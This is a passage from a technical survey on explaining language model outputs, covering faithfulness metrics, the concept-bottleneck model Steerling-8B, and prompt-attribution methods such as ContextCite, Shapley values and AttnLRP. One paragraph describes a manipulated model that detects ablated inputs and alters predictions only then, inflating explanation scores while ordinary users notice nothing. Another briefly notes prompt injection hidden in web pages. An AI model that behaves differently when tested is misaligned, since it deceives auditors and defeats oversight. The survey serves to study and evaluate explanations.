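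In one example, the review is "a gorgeous, witty, seductive movie" and the explanation is the words "gorgeous" and "seductive". When the other words are deleted, the explanation preserves 79 percent of the prediction and wins 92 percent of the time. When the other words are replaced with words from unrelated reviews, the same explanation of the same model preserves 39 percent and wins 68 percent of the time.

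In tests on seven small language models, deletion and replacement sometimes gave very different results. For one model from Meta's Llama 3.2 family, on a task about whether one sentence follows from another, attention scores had a win rate against random words of 86.4 percent with deletion and 42.6 percent with replacement. For a Qwen model on the same task, the win rates were 77.3 and 77.5 percent, which is much better evidence that the explanation identified words that mattered to the model. Deletion tended to inflate win rates on short texts, while replacement usually gave higher rates on long film reviews. Under deletion, explanations lost to random words more than half the time in 18 of 56 combinations of model, task and method. Several of these win rates were within three percentage points of 50 percent, so "no better than random" is a fairer description than "worse".

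Basu and Chakraborty also compared their test with raw comprehensiveness on step-by-step reasoning from ten leading models. The two assessments differed in 44 percent of cases, and in 92 percent of those the raw score was favourable but the win rate was not. Removing almost anything from the reasoning hurt the output, so nearly any explanation looked comprehensive.

High scores can also be engineered. *Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)* (2025), a survey, describes Fake-CAM, a deliberately wrong heat map that outperformed leading methods on the usual measures for images. *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks* (2023) presents a method that detects whether an input has been ablated and changes the model's predictions only if it has, so people using the model on ordinary text would not notice. On a dataset of medical trial reports, this raised the comprehensiveness of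 randomly chosen words from 0.05 to 0.65 and left the model's task score at 58.2. An outside auditor who relies on comprehensiveness therefore has to trust that the developer has not manipulated the model in this way.

The most direct way to test a measure of faithfulness is to apply it to explanations whose faithfulness is already known. *A Causal Lens for Evaluating Faithfulness Metrics* (Zaman and Srivastava, 2025) does this by editing facts in language models. For the question "Is Paris the capital of France?", one edited version of a model has Berlin as the capital and another has London. Both answer no, but for different reasons. The explanation "No, because Berlin is the capital" is therefore faithful to the first version and unfaithful to the second. A good measure should score it higher for the first, which random guessing would do half the time.

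Zaman and Srivastava tested seven measures for written explanations, some of them designed for chains of thought, on two models and four tasks. None did better than guessing in every trial. The most reliable measure, which checks whether the answer stays the same when the reasoning is paraphrased, was significantly better than chance in five of eight trials. No measure was significantly better than chance on questions that require several steps of reasoning. Measures that return only a yes or no did worst, with success rates near zero, because they usually returned the same result for both explanations being compared, and a tie counts as a failure. Success rates rose considerably when measures instead graded the change in the model's confidence. For one measure that replaces the reasoning with dots, the rate on fact-checking rose from 0.8 percent to 82 percent with one model, but reached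 only 28 percent with the other.

These results depend on the edits having worked. Zaman and Srivastava checked this by testing whether an edited model assigned a higher probability to the supposedly faithful explanation than to the unfaithful one. It nearly always did on fact-checking, but did so less than half the time on an analogy task, so the scores on that task may reflect failed edits as much as bad measures.

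## Generative models built to be transparent

Current tests often fail to distinguish faithful explanations of a language model from unfaithful ones, so some researchers prefer to build transparent models, which people can follow directly. Zachary Lipton distinguished three senses of transparency in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (2016). A model is simulatable if a person, given an input and the model's parameters, can work through every calculation in a reasonable time. It is decomposable if each input, parameter and calculation has an intuitive meaning. Algorithmic transparency concerns the training procedure. For example, people can prove that training a linear model will converge to a unique solution.

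No model with billions of parameters is simulatable. Each parameter takes part in roughly one multiplication and one addition per token, so a person doing one operation a second would need about 500 years to check a single token from a model with 8 billion parameters. Such models also lack algorithmic transparency for now, because developers know the rule that updates the parameters but cannot predict what network it will produce. A large model can be partly decomposable, since developers can give meanings to some of its components without doing so for the rest.

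Companies and regulators also use "transparency" to mean disclosure, such as publishing test results or the sources of the training data, which is separate from whether people can understand how a model works. Anyone can download the weights of an open model and still not know why it chose a word. A company can also keep a ten-line scoring formula secret, even though the formula would be easy to understand.

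### Rudin's argument

Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, made the best-known case for transparent models in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions and Use Interpretable Models Instead* (2019). Her argument runs roughly as follows:

1. A post hoc explanation that matched the model on every input would compute the same thing as the model, and nobody would need the original.
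2. An explanation simpler than the model must therefore be wrong for some inputs.
3. Users cannot tell which inputs those are, so they cannot fully trust the explanation or the model.
4. Interpretable models often perform as well as opaque ones.
5. People making high-stakes decisions should therefore use interpretable models.

The claim that an explanation must err somewhere is most convincing for surrogate models, which imitate the original. A surrogate that agrees with a classifier 90 percent of the time is wrong about it the other 10 percent. Imitating a generator is harder because the surrogate would have to match a whole distribution over texts. But many explanations don't imitate anything and can be incomplete without being false. One example is the claim that the first of the two French instructions was enough to produce a French answer.

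Rudin also objects to explanations that leave out too much. She shows that, for a photograph of a dog, the heat map of the evidence for "Siberian husky" looks almost the same as the one for "transverse flute". Such a map may correctly show which parts of the image the network used, but not how it used them.

Whether users can find the errors depends on their access to the model. Someone who can edit the prompt can delete the first instruction, run the model a few times and see whether the answer is still in French. A patient reading a chatbot's summary of a scan usually cannot run such a test.

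Rudin's premise about performance is the hardest to carry over to generative models. She based it largely on structured data with meaningful features, such as criminal records. In that case, a short list of rules using age, sex and past offences predicted rearrest about as well as COMPAS, a proprietary tool that US courts use. A short list of rules cannot generate competent prose. The survey *Towards Intrinsic Interpretability of Large Language Models* (Gao, Meng and colleagues, 2026) notes that transparent designs were long confined to simple models such as linear regression, which could not handle complex language tasks.

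Rudin's conclusion still applies when an organisation considers using a generator for a decision that a simpler model could make. A bank, for example, can score loan applications with a transparent formula, so it doesn't need a chatbot. For writing text or drawing pictures, following her advice requires a new kind of generator.

### Concept bottlenecks

One way to build a transparent generator is to make part of the network compute quantities that people have already named. Pang Wei Koh and colleagues did this for classifiers in *Concept Bottleneck Models* (2020). Their network takes a photograph of a bird, predicts attributes such as wing colour, and then predicts the species from those attributes alone. If the network gets the wing colour wrong, a user can correct it and see whether the predicted species changes.

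The final step is easy to follow, but the network can only use the listed attributes. Gao and colleagues describe the resulting loss of accuracy and a common remedy, which is to add a side channel for information the attributes don't cover. Some of the model's reasoning then passes through this unlabelled channel.

Generators need the side channel even more, because no list of attributes covers everything in a picture or a paragraph. *Concept Bottleneck Generative Models* (2024) added a set of unlabelled units alongside the units for named concepts. A training penalty pushes the vectors of the two sets towards right angles with each other, so that they carry different information.

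### How Steerling-8B works

In February 2026, Guide Labs, a San Francisco startup, released Steerling-8B, a language model with about 8 billion parameters that uses this design. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) describes the model and the company's own tests of it. Julius Adebayo, who runs Guide Labs, led the study in which researchers scrambled image classifiers to test their heat maps.

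Steerling is a diffusion model for text. Training replaces a random share of the tokens with a mask token, and the network learns to restore them. To write, the model starts with a block of 64 masks and fills in the position where it is most confident, then the next, until the block is complete. Because the model was trained on masked text, a researcher can ablate a word by masking it without creating the problem that Hase and colleagues raised, which is that ablation can give a model an unfamiliar input.

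The network's 32 layers produce a vector $h$ of 4,096 numbers for each position. An ordinary language model passes this vector straight to its output layer. Steerling first splits it into three parts:

$$h=\sum_{i}k_iK_i+\sum_{j}u_jU_j+\varepsilon$$

The first sum covers 33,732 named concepts, such as law, humour and politeness. Each has a learned vector $K_i$ and an activation $k_i$ between 0 and 1 that measures how strongly the concept is present. The second sum covers 101,196 unnamed concepts, which the model forms during training. The remainder $\varepsilon$ is what the concepts do not capture. In the final model, at most 32 named and 128 unnamed concepts are active at a position.

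The output layer computes the logit of a token $y$ as the dot product of $h$ with that token's weight vector $W_y$. A dot product with a sum is the sum of the dot products, so the logit splits in the same way:

$$\ell_y=\sum_i k_i\,(K_i\cdot W_y)+\sum_j u_j\,(U_j\cdot W_y)+\varepsilon\cdot W_y$$

Suppose a concept for tenancy law has an activation of 0.8 and its vector's dot product with the weights for "eviction" is 2.5. The concept then contributes 2.0 to the logit of "eviction". Setting its activation to zero, with everything else fixed, lowers the logit by exactly 2.0. The odds of "eviction" against a token that the concept doesn't affect fall by a factor of $e^2$, about 7.4.

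These contributions explain a single logit, but the model's choice of token depends only on differences between logits. A concept that added 2.0 to every token's logit would leave the token probabilities unchanged, yet it could rank as the largest contribution. Subtracting the concept's contribution to the logit of a foil (an alternative token), as in Yin and Neubig's contrastive scores, would fix this.

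The three parts always add up exactly to the original $h$, because $\varepsilon$ is defined as whatever is left over. Any language model's vector can be split just as exactly along any list of directions. If someone set the tenancy concept to zero and then recalculated $\varepsilon$, the new $\varepsilon$ would make up the difference and the output would stay the same. The split is informative only if $\varepsilon$ is small and the concepts are named correctly, and both depend on the training.

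Guide Labs therefore adds three losses to the basic task of restoring masked words. The first rewards activations that match labels on the training text, the second trains the unnamed concepts to capture what the named ones leave out, and the third penalises correlation between the two groups. Guide Labs also randomly drops $\varepsilon$ during training so that the model learns to work without it.

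*Scaling Interpretable Language Models to 8 Billion Parameters* (Ismail, Nguyen and Adebayo, 2025) describes an earlier design with no remainder. When Guide Labs compared the two designs in a smaller model, removing the remainder lowered accuracy on HellaSwag, a test of common-sense sentence completion, from about 0.36 to 0.31. Guessing scores 0.25, so the model lost nearly half of its advantage over guessing. The company kept the remainder. Its release announcement, *Steerling-8B* (2026), reports that removing the remainder from the finished model has only a small effect on several benchmarks. Both results can be true if the remainder matters more during training than afterwards.

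#### Where the names come from

Guide Labs split 6.6 million documents into 44 million chunks of a few sentences each. An open language model from the French company Mistral tagged every chunk with its topics, purpose and tone, producing about 14 million distinct tags. A program grouped the tags into 80,000 clusters and discarded the incoherent ones. The Mistral model named the remaining clusters, and the program merged near-duplicates. A smaller network then learned to recognise the resulting concepts and labelled some 11 billion chunks of training text.

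The labels say that a concept occurs somewhere in a chunk, but not where. Training therefore combines the activations $k_{c,t}$ of a concept $c$ at the masked tokens $t$ into the probability that it occurs at least once:

$$k_c^{\mathrm{chunk}}=1-\prod_{t}(1-k_{c,t})$$

One strong activation or many weak ones can satisfy the label. An activation of 0.02 at each of 100 tokens gives a combined probability of 0.87. So the labels alone do not teach the model which word expresses a concept, and Guide Labs reports contributions for whole chunks.

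The company also tested whether people recognise the concepts. Nine annotators judged a sample of 100 concepts, seeing only the words that were unusually common in each concept's chunks. In 55 percent of their responses they judged that the words formed a recognisable concept, and in 17 percent they called the words incoherent. In a blind comparison covering 34 concepts, annotators rated how well names fit the concepts, giving the Mistral model's names 3.98 out of 5 and names written by other people 3.50.

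That is good evidence that the names describe the text, but Steerling's internal vector for a concept could still represent something else. To check this, Guide Labs listed the tokens that each vector promotes most and had the Mistral model that wrote the names rate how well the tokens matched them. The average rating was 3.77 out of 5. Human ratings would be a useful check, since the model was rating names it had written itself.

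### How much of the output has a name

Guide Labs measures the concepts' share of a prediction by adding up the sizes of the contributions, ignoring their signs:

$$\text{share}=\frac{|\text{named}|+|\text{unnamed}|}{|\text{named}|+|\text{unnamed}|+|\text{remainder}|}$$

On held-out text, the share averages 0.876, so about 12 percent of the total goes through the remainder. But the 0.876 includes both named and unnamed concepts, and a reader who wants an explanation in words needs the share for named concepts alone.

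*Can You See What's Inside?* (Morishige, 2026) gives an outside user's rough estimate of how much named concepts contribute to Steerling's output. In the sentence "Python is a popular programming language", named concepts accounted for 7 to 18 percent of the contribution, depending on the token, and unnamed concepts accounted for most of the rest. Morishige tested only that sentence and did not spell out the calculation. If that sentence is typical, more than four-fifths of what drives Steerling's output has no name from the training labels.

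Guide Labs' share can also mislead because it is based on absolute values. Suppose the named concepts add 4 to a logit, the unnamed concepts subtract 4 and the remainder adds 1. The concepts' share is then 8/9, or 89 percent, even though they cancel out and the remainder accounts for the entire logit. The published average does not show how often this happens.

People can name the unnamed concepts afterwards. Guide Labs does this in *Discovering Human-understandable Concepts in Steerling-8B* (2026) by looking for a theme in the tokens that each concept promotes. It found concepts for British spelling, typing errors and the word "you" in six languages. On its measure of coherence, the unnamed concepts mostly scored 0.20 to 0.30 and the named ones 0.35 to 0.45. The labels added afterwards are post hoc explanations, so they raise the same questions about correctness as sparse autoencoders, which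 people apply to ordinary models after training.

### Performance and scaling

Steerling averages 51.6 percent on seven benchmarks, compared with 48.2 for Meta's Llama 2 7B and 60.0 for its Llama 3 8B. The Llama models date from 2023 and 2024 and are far behind the best models of late 2026. Madsen and colleagues emphasise that comparable models used 2 to 16 times as much computing power. The gap with Llama 3 is wider after training to follow instructions, when Steerling scores 33.6 percent on a different set of six benchmarks and Llama 3 scores 55.4. Since the models also differ in their data and amount of training, the gap does not measure how much interpretability reduces performance.

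Guide Labs trained smaller autoregressive and diffusion models with and without the concept module. As computing power increased, the error fell slightly faster in the models with the module. Madsen and colleagues conclude that the module worsens performance slightly, by an amount that doesn't grow with scale. They acknowledge that the faster improvement is partly an artefact, because the long list of concepts handicaps the smallest models. The module makes up about 89 percent of the parameters in the smallest model and 4 percent in Steerling.

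The evidence also covers a narrower range of computing power than the company's description suggests. Madsen and colleagues describe a range of three orders of magnitude, but the budgets they list for these runs differ by a factor of only about 50. Steerling used roughly 250 times as much computing power as the largest run, and Guide Labs compares it with other companies' models, not with an otherwise identical model that lacks the module. A curve fitted to the small models predicted a loss of 2.61 for Steerling, and the actual loss was 2.72. The fixed penalty is therefore plausible at 8 billion parameters, but nobody has measured it at that size.

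Steerling's training also shows how little algorithmic transparency developers have. In a small trial, a schedule that masked more and more tokens over time looked slightly better than masking at random rates. In the full run, Steerling's score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, peaked around the midpoint and then fell by about a quarter. After the run, Guide Labs traced the decline to the schedule, and reversed it by training on a further 150 billion tokens with a different schedule and more varied data.

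### Steering by concept

If a concept's name accurately describes what its vector does, adding that vector to the computation should change the text accordingly. Morishige gave Steerling the opening "When renting an apartment, the most important thing to consider is". The model continued with location and nearby amenities. When Morishige strengthened a tenancy-law concept, the model wrote about late rent and evictions instead. At higher strengths, the output broke down into repeated tokens.

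Guide Labs tested 72 randomly chosen concepts. A language model gave each text two scores from 0 to 2, one for the presence of the concept and one for quality. The company averaged each score and combined the two averages with a harmonic mean, which is low if either average is low.

| Method | Concept present | Text quality | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 0.03 | 1.11 | 0.07 |
| Concept described in the prompt | 0.91 | 1.59 | 1.16 |
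| Steering, before further training | 1.07 | 0.97 | 1.02 |
| Steering, after further training | 1.25 | 1.06 | 1.15 |

Steering made the concept more prominent than a prompt did but reduced quality more, so the combined scores were about equal. Before Guide Labs trained the model to respond to steering, roughly a third of the concepts never became active, however strongly the researchers steered. The model's earlier training had not included such interventions. The further training used about 400 million tokens, in which every word had its own concept labels.

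The need for this extra training shows a limit of the exact formula. The formula predicts the effect of editing the final sum, but Guide Labs steers by adding the concept's vector in earlier layers, and the formula does not cover how the rest of the network processes that change.

### Leakage and the layers below

A unit that predicts a concept may also carry other information, a problem researchers call leakage. Madsen and colleagues give the example of a concept named "sports" that also encodes gender. Its contribution to the output would still be numerically exact, but anyone reading the name would misunderstand what information the model had used. A single activation can carry little hidden information because it only makes one fixed vector longer or shorter, but the precise values of up to 32 named concepts active at each position could together carry a great deal.

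To keep the network from encoding extra information in the exact values of its activations, Guide Labs feeds the output layer the true labels instead, which are either present or absent. It did this all the time early in training and about half the time later. In a trial where the proportion fell to zero, the match between concept vectors and their names stalled at 2.6 out of 5, compared with 3.7 when the proportion stayed at one half.

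In the last stage of the main training, however, the proportion fell to zero, because a model in use has no true labels. The match stayed near 3.8, which is encouraging, but this score measures which words a vector promotes, not what its activation encodes. A more direct test would be to try to predict an author's gender from the activations of concepts unrelated to gender.

Guide Labs tracks overlap between the named and unnamed concepts. Its measure rose from 1.55 to 2.86 when the company trained the model to follow instructions, and Madsen and colleagues do not know why. More overlap makes it harder to tell which group led the model to produce a word.

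A pseudonymous forum post with the same title as the announcement, *Steerling-8B*, warns that training a model to match concept labels could make it look interpretable without the concepts having any effect on its decisions. This is wrong for the final step, because the concept activations enter the sum that determines the logits, and changing one while holding the rest fixed changes the output by a known amount. The worry that the model may only look interpretable is still reasonable, because training on the labels rewards a unit for being active when the label applies, and a unit can do that while also serving some other purpose.

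Another objection is that an exact contribution from a concept does not explain why the concept was active, because the 32 layers that compute the activations are an ordinary opaque network. If Steerling answers an arithmetic problem with "42", the contributions might show that a concept for numbers made that token more likely, but not how the model calculated the answer. For difficult questions, people usually want to understand the steps before the last one.

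Madsen and colleagues accept this point and say that they guarantee answers to particular questions about the output, but do not claim to make every neuron understandable. Ismail and colleagues propose tracing each concept's activation back to the prompt with integrated gradients, which is also used to produce heat maps for images. This connects the prompt to the concepts and the concepts to the output, but only the step from concepts to output is an exact sum. The step from prompt to concepts depends on integrated gradients, whose faithfulness is open to the same doubts as before. In Lipton's terms, only Steerling's final step is decomposable, and only to the extent that its concepts have accurate names.

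### Prototypes, word senses and sparse weights

*Prototype Language Models* (Ley, Nguyen et al., 2026) describes language models that build each prediction from a small number of prototypes, learned vectors that each stand for a group of similar training examples. No prototype can count against a prediction, so the explanation consists only of examples that support it. Tracing an output to the training data is about 500 times faster than with post hoc methods that use the same amount of memory. Adjusting the weight of prototypes raised accuracy by about 3 percentage points, and suppressing some of them removed unwanted behaviour without retraining. As with Steerling, though, an opaque network chooses which prototypes to use, and the explanation doesn't cover that choice.

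Backpack language models, which John Hewitt and colleagues introduced in 2023, give every word several vectors for its different senses. The model predicts the next word from a weighted sum of the sense vectors of the words so far. The vectors do not change with context, so once a person has worked out what one means, that meaning holds in every sentence. The weights do depend on context, and an ordinary network computes them. A Backpack with 170 million parameters matched the loss of an ordinary model with 124 million.

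In *Weight-sparse Transformers Have Interpretable Circuits* (2025), researchers at OpenAI tried to make the layers themselves readable. They forced most of the model's weights to be zero, so that each neuron had only a few connections. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in a thousand was nonzero. They then removed every part of the model that it didn't need for a given simple task. The remaining part was about 16 times smaller than the equivalent part of an ordinary model with the same loss.

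One of these tasks was to close quoted text in computer code with the right kind of quotation mark. In the remaining circuit, one neuron detects that a quotation mark is present and another distinguishes single from double marks. An attention step then copies the type to the end of the text, where the model outputs the matching mark. A person can follow this whole computation, including the steps that Steerling leaves opaque, so the circuit is close to simulatable for this one narrow task.

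The sparse models needed 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power as ordinary models of similar ability. The researchers also had trouble keeping them interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. Steerling has a few hundred times that many parameters.

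## Tracing an output to parts of the prompt

For ordinary, opaque models, the prompt is the easiest place to look for the causes of an output. It often contains far more than a question. For example, an assistant that searches the web may add a dozen articles to the prompt, and a reader may want to know which of them the answer came from.

Tracing an output to parts of the prompt can mean either corroborative or contributive attribution. Corroborative attribution finds passages that support a statement, like the sources cited in a footnote. Contributive attribution finds the passages that caused the model to write the statement, including any that it misread. The method introduced in *ContextCite* (Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues, 2024) and the others below are contributive.

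### Removing sentences at random

ContextCite scores the sentences of a context in five steps:

1. Split the context into $d$ sources, usually sentences.
2. Keep or remove each source at random with equal probability, and record the choice as a vector $v$ of ones (kept) and zeros (removed).
3. Run the model on what remains and record $f(v)$, the probability it gives to the original response.
4. Repeat this, for example 32 times.
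5. Fit a linear model to the results:

$$\log\frac{f(v)}{1-f(v)}\approx b+\sum_{i=1}^{d}w_iv_i$$

The weight $w_i$ is the score of source $i$. The left side is the log-odds of the response, which are unbounded and so suit a linear model better than probabilities.

In an example about the weather in Antarctica, the context had 98 sentences, but ContextCite used only 32 runs. Ordinary regression cannot find 98 weights from 32 results, so ContextCite uses LASSO, a form of regression that penalises large weights and sets most weights to zero. This works when a statement depends on only a few sentences, and Cohen-Wang and colleagues found that most statements do. In the Antarctic example, two sentences accounted for nearly all of the effect.

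ContextCite tested its scores by removing new random sets of sentences and checking whether the scores predicted which removals would lower the probability of the original response most. With 32 runs of the model, the method matched or beat the alternatives, including removing each sentence separately. The models tested, Llama-3-8B and Phi-3-mini, are now old, but the method works with any model whose output probabilities are available.

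ContextCite also helps detect prompt injection, an attack that hides instructions in a web page or document that the model will read. It gave the hidden instruction the highest score more than 95 percent of the time. This is an easy case for a linear model, though, because a single source has an overwhelming effect on the output.

### When an answer needs two passages

Many questions in HotpotQA, a question-answering benchmark, require information from two passages. Suppose a question asks where a film's director was born. One retrieved passage names the director and the other gives the director's birthplace. Let the explained quantity be 1 when the prompt contains both passages and 0 otherwise.

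Removing either passage lowers the quantity from 1 to 0, so leave-one-out scoring gives each passage a score of 1. The scores add up to 2, which is a problem only if they are supposed to be shares of the original 1. Each score correctly indicates that the model would fail without that passage.

Shapley values do divide the total into shares. Lloyd Shapley introduced them in 1953 to split the winnings of a cooperative game among its players. For a set $N$ of $n$ passages, the value of passage $i$ is

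$$\phi_i=\sum_{S\subseteq N\setminus\{i\}}\frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\left[f(S\cup\{i\})-f(S)\right]$$

This is the average change from adding passage $i$ to the prompt, taken over every order in which the passages could be added. Whichever of the film passage and the biography comes first adds 0 and the other then adds 1, so each averages 0.5.

Shapley proved that no other rule satisfies four axioms. The scores must add up to the difference between the output with all passages and the output with none. Two passages with identical effects must get equal scores. A passage that never changes the output must get zero. And if the quantity being explained is the sum of two others, each passage's score must be the sum of its scores for those two. The first two axioms force the score of 0.5 here. They are reasonable if a company wants to divide a payment between two publishers, but someone checking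 whether the answer depends on the biography has no reason to require them.

A linear model fitted to all four combinations, without the log-odds or the LASSO penalty, also gives each passage 0.5. It predicts 0.75 with both passages and 0.25 with one, so it wrongly suggests that one passage gets the model part of the way. The agreement with Shapley values disappears if the answer needs three passages:

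| Method | Score per passage, two needed | Score per passage, three needed | Question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | 1 | 1 | What does the output lose without this passage? |
| Shapley value | 1/2 | 1/3 | What is this passage's share of the total? |
| Linear fit to random removals | 1/2 | 1/4 | How much does this passage add, on average, to a random selection of the others? |

Shapley values would also be 0.5 each if either passage were enough alone, as either French instruction was. So a reader cannot tell from these scores whether deleting one passage would destroy the answer or leave it unchanged. Running the model on all four combinations of the two passages would show which. With 20 passages there are more than a million combinations, so practical methods sample them.

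Another option is to attribute the output to groups of features, as *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) proposes. The paper proves that separate scores fail even for some very simple functions whose features form a single correlated group. In the film example, the pair of passages would get a score of 1, and neither passage would need its own score.

### Passing scores back through the network

A researcher with access to the model's weights can trace the output backwards instead of running the model many times. The simplest way is to compute the gradient. If the film example is written as $f=v_1v_2$, the gradient at the full prompt is 1 for each passage, the same score that leave-one-out gives.

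Integrated gradients, which Mukund Sundararajan and colleagues introduced in 2017, averages the gradient along a straight path from a baseline input $x'$ to the actual input $x$:

$$\phi_j=(x_j-x'_j)\int_0^1\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_j}\left(x'+\alpha(x-x')\right)d\alpha$$

If both passages are absent at the baseline, the gradient for the first passage at a fraction $\alpha$ of the way along the path is $\alpha$, and its integral is 0.5. In a language model, the path runs through the embeddings, the vectors that represent tokens. Most points on the path do not correspond to any word, so the gradients there are computed on inputs that did not appear in training.

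Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) starts with the output score, called its relevance, and divides it among the units of each earlier layer until it reaches the prompt. In a linear layer, unit $i$ has activation $x_i$ and feeds unit $j$ through weight $W_{ji}$, and its relevance is

$$R_i=\sum_j\frac{W_{ji}x_i}{z_j+\varepsilon}R_j$$

where $z_j$ is the total input to unit $j$ and $\varepsilon$ is a small number that prevents division by zero. If a unit with relevance 8 received inputs of 3 and 1, they get 6 and 2.

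Transformers, the networks behind most language models, also multiply computed quantities together, which this rule does not cover. *AttnLRP* (Achtibat, Hatefi and colleagues, 2024) splits the relevance of a product equally between its factors. It derives a separate rule for the softmax, in which a constant term absorbs some relevance, so the final scores may not add up exactly to the output.

A test of AttnLRP on Llama 2 7B replaced words in order of importance and measured the gap between replacing the least important first and the most important first. For next-word prediction on Wikipedia, AttnLRP scored 10.93, integrated gradients 4.05, gradient-times-input 0.18 and random scores −0.07. This is a deletion test, so its ranking of the methods may depend on what replaces the words.

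Equal splitting gives the Shapley value for a single product with a baseline of zero, but not necessarily for a chain of products. *When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (You, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of multiplying 2, 3 and 4 to get 24. Computing this as $(2\times3)\times4$ gives the three numbers relevances of 6, 6 and 12, while computing it as $2\times(3\times4)$ gives them 12, 6 and 6. Leave-one-out gives each number 24 in both cases, and the Shapley values are 8 each. LRP's scores therefore depend on how the program is written as well as on what it computes. The paper confirms the effect in small networks without a softmax. Its importance in ordinary transformers is less clear, because the softmax prevents this simple regrouping.

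You et al. also found that, on BERT, an older variant that ignores how the attention weights were computed agreed better with leave-one-out than AttnLRP did. AttnLRP had beaten that variant on deletion tests, so the better method depends on the test.

#### Tracing real mistakes

Tan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Contrastive Attribution in the Wild*, used AttnLRP to investigate model mistakes on four benchmarks. They attributed the difference in logits between the first wrong token and a token that would have led to a correct output. The prompts for one set of agent tasks averaged 12,374 tokens.

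In one case, a small Qwen model was about to write a comma even though the user had forbidden commas. In the attribution, the word "commas" in the instruction should have counted against the comma, but it did so only in a larger Qwen model. Across the benchmarks, the most common pattern was too little weight on relevant words, and masking about two of the highest-scoring tokens was usually enough to change the wrong prediction.

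The researchers could use only about 200 of their 926 failures, because they required a single replacement token that corrected the answer. They also read the heat maps to judge whether an attribution explained a failure, which is partly a judgment of plausibility. Many mathematical errors remained unexplained. When a model wrote the wrong digit after calculating $1.0175^{20}$, scores for the words in the problem could not show where the calculation went wrong.

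### What complete and linear scores cannot settle

Shapley values and integrated gradients are both complete and linear. An attribution method is complete if its scores add up to the difference between the model's output and its average output on the baseline. It is linear if, when the model is a sum of functions of single features, each feature's score depends only on that feature's function. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves that scores with these properties can be no better than guessing for some questions about a model.

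The questions concern what happens when one feature changes slightly, for example whether the output rises or falls. Suppose a user chooses between two such hypotheses by looking only at the scores. Let specificity be the probability of accepting the first hypothesis when it is true, and sensitivity the probability of accepting the second when that is true, each for the least favourable model. The theorem states that

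$$\text{specificity}\le 1-\text{sensitivity}$$

A coin flip achieves one half on both, and any rule based on the scores that improves one lowers the other by at least as much.

Two models with a single feature each show why. Let the feature's baseline be 0 and its current value 1. Model A returns the feature itself, so its output rises steadily from 0 to 1. Model B's output rises from 0 to 2 at the halfway point, then falls to 1 at the current value and keeps falling beyond it. A complete method must give the feature a score of 1 in both models, because both outputs differ from the baseline output by 1. But increasing the feature further would raise A's output and lower B's.

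The theorem has two conditions. First, the feature must be able to vary continuously around its current value, and the baseline must include values outside the range the question is about. Bilodeau and colleagues say the proof extends to discrete features with more than a few possible values. Second, the class of possible models must be rich enough to combine the behaviour being asked about with different straight-line behaviour elsewhere. Neural networks easily meet this condition.

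The theorem does not directly cover Shapley values for passages, because a passage is either present or absent. The film example still has a similar ambiguity, since the scores are the same whether the output requires both passages or either one is enough. The theorem applies more directly to integrated gradients, which treats embeddings as continuous.

The result is about what the scores guarantee across a whole class of models, so the scores might be more reliable for a particular trained network. To test this, Bilodeau and colleagues trained small networks on eight datasets. Shapley-based scores and integrated gradients did about as well as guessing in almost every experiment. Plain gradients and LIME sometimes did much better on tabular data, but no method did well on images.

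A gradient still correctly describes the effect of a sufficiently small change, and most attribution methods work for linear models. A user can also test a feature directly by changing it and running the model again. Bilodeau and colleagues calculate that about 20,000 runs would be enough to detect whether a model is sensitive to any of ten pixels, more than 90 percent of the time and without false alarms. This assumes that the output cannot change faster than the input. Checking whether an answer depended on one passage takes only one run without the passage, or several if the model samples its answers.

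### Attention as an explanation

Each attention head in a transformer computes its own weights for how much to draw on each earlier token, and a model can have more than a thousand heads. These weights are a convenient candidate explanation for an output because the model has already computed them.

Sarthak Jain and Byron Wallace argued against treating attention weights as explanations in *Attention is not Explanation* (2019). They found that the weights correlated poorly with gradients, and that they could often change the weights greatly with little effect on the output. Sarah Wiegreffe and Yuval Pinter replied in *Attention is not not Explanation* (2019) that a model learns its attention weights along with its other parameters, so swapping in different weights for one input is weak evidence about the weights it learned. They also pointed out that whether attention explains an output depends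 on what people mean by an explanation. If the purpose is to predict the effect of removing part of a prompt, researchers can test attention weights by removing that part and checking how the output changes.

In the ContextCite experiments, attention averaged over all heads was nearly as good as ContextCite for Llama-3-8B but much worse for Phi-3-mini. Averaging is crude because heads do different things. *On Mechanistic Circuits for Extractive Question-Answering* (2025) traces answers using a single head in Vicuna, an older model. That head puts most of its attention weight on the words in the context that contain the answer.

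Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry (2025), in *Learning to Attribute with Attention*, let data decide which heads to use. Their method, AT2, gives each head $h$ in layer $\ell$ a coefficient $\theta_{\ell h}$ and scores source $s$ as

$$w(s)=\sum_{\ell,h}\theta_{\ell h}\,A_{\ell h}(s)$$

where $A_{\ell h}(s)$ is the attention the head gives to the source while the model writes the response. To learn the coefficients, the researchers took 2,000 examples, removed random tokens 32 times from each, and chose the coefficients that best predicted the changes in probability. The same coefficients then work for new prompts. AT2 was about as accurate as fitting a new linear model with many removals for every response, even for a Phi model on which average attention did badly.

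Attention weights contain information about what a model uses, though averaging can hide it. However, AT2 adds up separate scores, so it cannot represent cases where two passages are useful only together.

### The cost of long outputs

Removing tokens one at a time from a 12,000-token prompt takes 12,000 runs of the model. ContextCite reduces this to a few dozen by removing many sentences at once. Each run also gives the probability of every token in the original response, so the same runs can score each response sentence.

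AttnLRP needs roughly one backward pass for each quantity it explains, however long the prompt is. But explaining every token of a long response requires a separate pass per token, and each pass takes longer as the text grows.

AT2 does most of its computation in advance, during training. Training takes about 64,000 runs, as many as ContextCite needs for 2,000 responses at 32 runs each. After training, scoring a response takes less than half the time of a single run.

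Kang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Real-Time Visual Attribution Streaming in Thinking Model*, applied the same idea to models that reason at length about an image. Their estimator learns from attention weights how much each image region affects each reasoning step. Training took about 4.5 hours on one graphics processor. On an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model, the estimator took 0.024 seconds per ten tokens, compared with 2.6 seconds for AttnLRP. At those rates, a 10,000-token chain of thought would take 24 seconds instead of 43 minutes.

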